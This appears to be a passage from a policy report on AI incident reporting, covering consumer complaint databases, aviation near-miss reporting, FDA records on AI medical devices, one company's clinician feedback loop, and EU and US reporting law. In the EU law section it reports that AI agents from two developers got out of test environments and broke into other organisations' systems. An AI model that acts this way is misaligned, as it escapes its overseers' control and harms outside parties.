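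Outsiders now have a harder time finding such trends. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau was concerned that they are one-sided. They are, but a company's account would be too. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the bureau would also drop its charts, and that consumer advocates expected patterns of misconduct to become less visible. The news organisation ProPublica had drawn on the written accounts in several investigations, according to Jacobs (2026) in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*. Researchers can still count complaints in the bureau's existing categories, but they will struggle to find problems that fit none of them.

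### Protecting people who report

A pilot who misheard an instruction and descended too far may be the only person who knows why it happened, and has good reason to keep quiet. US aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and airlines, but it gave the running of the system to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use them in enforcement. Pilots who report can also gain some protection from penalties such as licence suspension.

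The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim cite evidence that the reports have revealed hazards that no other source had shown. Many reports describe near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than accidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm.

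Protection does not guarantee that people will take part. The US rail regulator copied the aviation system and had NASA run its version too, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the industry early in the design, and trade unions back some of its other voluntary programmes. AI companies have almost no unions and compete intensely, so Wei and Heim are unsure whether the aviation model would work for them.

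### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already receives reports about AI products, because makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. By August 2024 the agency had authorised about 950 devices with AI functions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines what the reports show about the devices' safety, using data on 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

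Two products, one that identifies microbes in patients' samples and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues warn that these are not necessarily the worst products, because the database does not record how often people used each device, and the makers of these two may have been more diligent about reporting. Two reports on a patient-monitoring platform, which would rank near the bottom by number of reports, described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

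The records also lacked basic details, usually more often than those for medical devices in general.

| Detail missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts give 65%, but even 65% is well above the figure for all devices. These gaps make it hard to investigate AI devices, which may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

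The categories were unreliable too. Only two reports recorded a death, and according to the written accounts, the device was not to blame for either. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its software for examining blood flow to the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease, but it later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Anyone who counted only the categories would have blamed the device in all three cases.

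Some faults do not fit into a report about one patient. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may still be accurate, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly overestimating the risk, but no single patient or doctor would have seen that. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless, and nobody would think to report that as a malfunction.

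Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results and how well the device works for different groups. Hospitals would get a label, like those on food, listing the groups the maker had tested the device on. If the maker had tested it only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic treating young Black women in California would know to be careful.

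The quarterly checks are the more important proposal because they could reveal faults that no individual would report. But manufacturers would be assessing their own products and have to notice when their patients had changed. Independent inspections of the underlying data would make the results more credible. Better categories in regulators' databases would also help. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several such databases that required much manual work because the naming systems had no codes for AI.

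Regulators and manufacturers sometimes act on faults. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study which found that 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. That figure does not show how many faulty devices remained on the market.

### A feedback loop in one product

A company can connect reports to repairs much more closely than a national database can. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe how Canvas Medical handled comments on Hyperscribe, its AI agent that turns recordings of appointments into updates to patients' records. Canvas employs several of the researchers, including the lead author. Clinicians could comment during or after an appointment, and sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. The company linked each one to an internal investigation record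 and sorted the outcomes into six categories:

- an improvement to the software
- a question back to the clinician
- an explanation that the system was working as designed
- a request for a new feature
- a longer technical investigation
- a customised setting for one organisation

One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a patient's father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Because Hyperscribe keeps a record of each stage of its work, engineers could trace the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling voices apart. After that, only two more comments mentioned such errors.

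Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, and positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agent improved. The percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and clinicians who saw many errors may have stopped using the product or commenting on it. An error rate per appointment would have been more informative.

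Before releasing a change, Canvas tested it on 823 cases with scoring rules, most of which clinicians had written. Median scores rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, but almost all the gain came when the company adopted newer underlying models. Earlier changes to instructions and data formats had made no visible difference to the median. Those changes may still have been useful, since fixing a rare fault may not affect a median. The tests also could not detect problems with the controls, such as a paused recording that users could not stop. Clinicians had complained about those problems directly.

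The published results are also less complete than the description of the process. They list only 19 outcomes for the 107 comments. Purely positive comments needed none, but many complaints also have no published result. Six of the outcomes were improvements and seven were explanations to the customer. These explanations may be correct, but the company itself decides whether its product is at fault or the doctor has misunderstood it. An outside reviewer could check a sample of these cases and should start with the most serious. Among the first should be the mixing of data between patients with no clear cause, which the company gives as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation.

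### Designing a reporting system for AI

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and health care, to see which arrangements might suit general-purpose AI. They distinguish between systems meant to help people learn from mistakes and systems meant to hold someone accountable, two purposes that tend to require opposite design choices.

| Choice | For learning | For accountability |
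|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Staff, users, outside researchers | Companies |
| What they report | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly severe harm |
| Who receives it | A body that cannot punish the reporter | A regulator |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Usually not | Usually, with penalties for silence |
| Is the reporter named? | Often anonymous or known only to the recipient | The company is known to the regulator |
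| What follows | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders or fines |

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow list of severe events, while letting users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly would get some protection from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent. The list would start short, because a long one could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and would grow as regulators gained experience.

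A short list would leave out much bias, a drawback they acknowledge only briefly. Bias often consists of many small harms, such as a slightly higher denial rate for one group, and no single case would count as severe. A system that began with disasters would depend on voluntary reports to find this kind of harm. Those reports would need good forms, but Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for users to report harm and that some existing forms did not ask clearly what had happened.

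Information about an AI fault can be scattered among the developer, a company that built a product on the model, and the product's users. Wei and Heim suggest several reporting channels for different groups, with common standards so that someone can combine the reports. In US cybersecurity, a lack of coordination has left 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Gailmard and colleagues propose using existing reporting systems where possible, so that the FDA would receive reports about medical AI and aviation bodies would receive reports about AI in aircraft. This would save money and use the agencies' expertise, but the FDA's records on AI devices suggest that existing forms would need considerable changes.

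Gailmard and colleagues accept that policymakers would still need to know how many people use a model, and for what. Developers have this information, so a reporting law could require them to submit it with their incident reports.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died, and may send an incomplete report first.

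In practice this duty cannot take effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply, and the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Act also allows anyone to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections, but the Act does not set a number or pattern of complaints that requires an inspection. A complaint that a hiring tool breaks the high-risk rules will have little effect until those rules apply.

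Developers of the most capable general-purpose models are already subject to separate rules and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

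The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though rules cover particular products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also lets the public submit reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

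*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, recommended this kind of reporting three months before California passed its law. It pointed out that regulators may already have the powers to deal with many of the harms such reporting reveals. It also advised setting thresholds to suit a policy's purpose and revising them as the technology changes. The present thresholds suit a policy aimed at preventing catastrophes. If the city's chatbot gave thousands of people a wrong payment date, the error would probably still fall below all of them.

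### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that evaluations by outsiders lead to changes. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

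In 154 of the 179 cases (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, the company had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connect it to the finding. Governments did not do much better. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

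The 86% may include risks that companies addressed without announcing the fix, or while crediting their own staff, as YouTube may have done after Mozilla's RegretsReporter project. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The study is therefore better evidence that companies seldom disclose what they do with outside findings than that they do nothing. When a company does not announce a fix, the evaluator cannot check whether it worked, and other developers cannot copy it.

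The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, like those in finance, transport and the drug industry. The CFPB's complaint system requires financial companies to respond by a deadline. They almost always do, but more than half of their responses offer only an explanation. A similar rule alone would probably lead AI developers to answer many findings with a reason for not making changes. Even those answers would be useful, because an evaluator could challenge the reason, and a regulator could see which serious findings a company had rejected.

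### Learning or blame

Those who want reporting systems to focus on learning argue that punishment discourages people from sharing information. Individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect to be sued may also keep fewer records, so investigators have less to examine even after a serious accident.

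The opposing argument is that companies change when harm becomes expensive. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. People who have been harmed want compensation, which a list of anonymous lessons will not provide. Secrecy can also protect the wrong people, as when manufacturers have used confidential court settlements to keep product defects from the public.

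Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for the two purposes, because a single one rarely serves both well. A doctor could then report a near miss with an AI scribe to a body that would keep the doctor's name secret, while the scribe's maker would still have to report serious injuries to a regulator. The confidential system should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If a patient received the wrong dose, the doctor's confidential account might stay out of court, but the patient could still use the medical record and the software's logs.

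Legal protection for reports is harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. After a plane crash, independent investigators can recover the flight recorders, whereas an AI company often controls both the report and nearly all the other evidence. If the law protects the company's report and the company then deletes its logs, the victim may have no evidence. Protection for reports should therefore come with a duty to preserve the underlying records.

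The Commission will face the same problem if it investigates Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents they disclosed. Heavy fines could lead other developers to disclose less about their failures, but if the Commission promised never to act on a disclosure, a company could escape punishment for negligence by confessing to it. The Commission could reduce the fine for a company that reported promptly and kept its records, and punish concealment more severely than the original failure.
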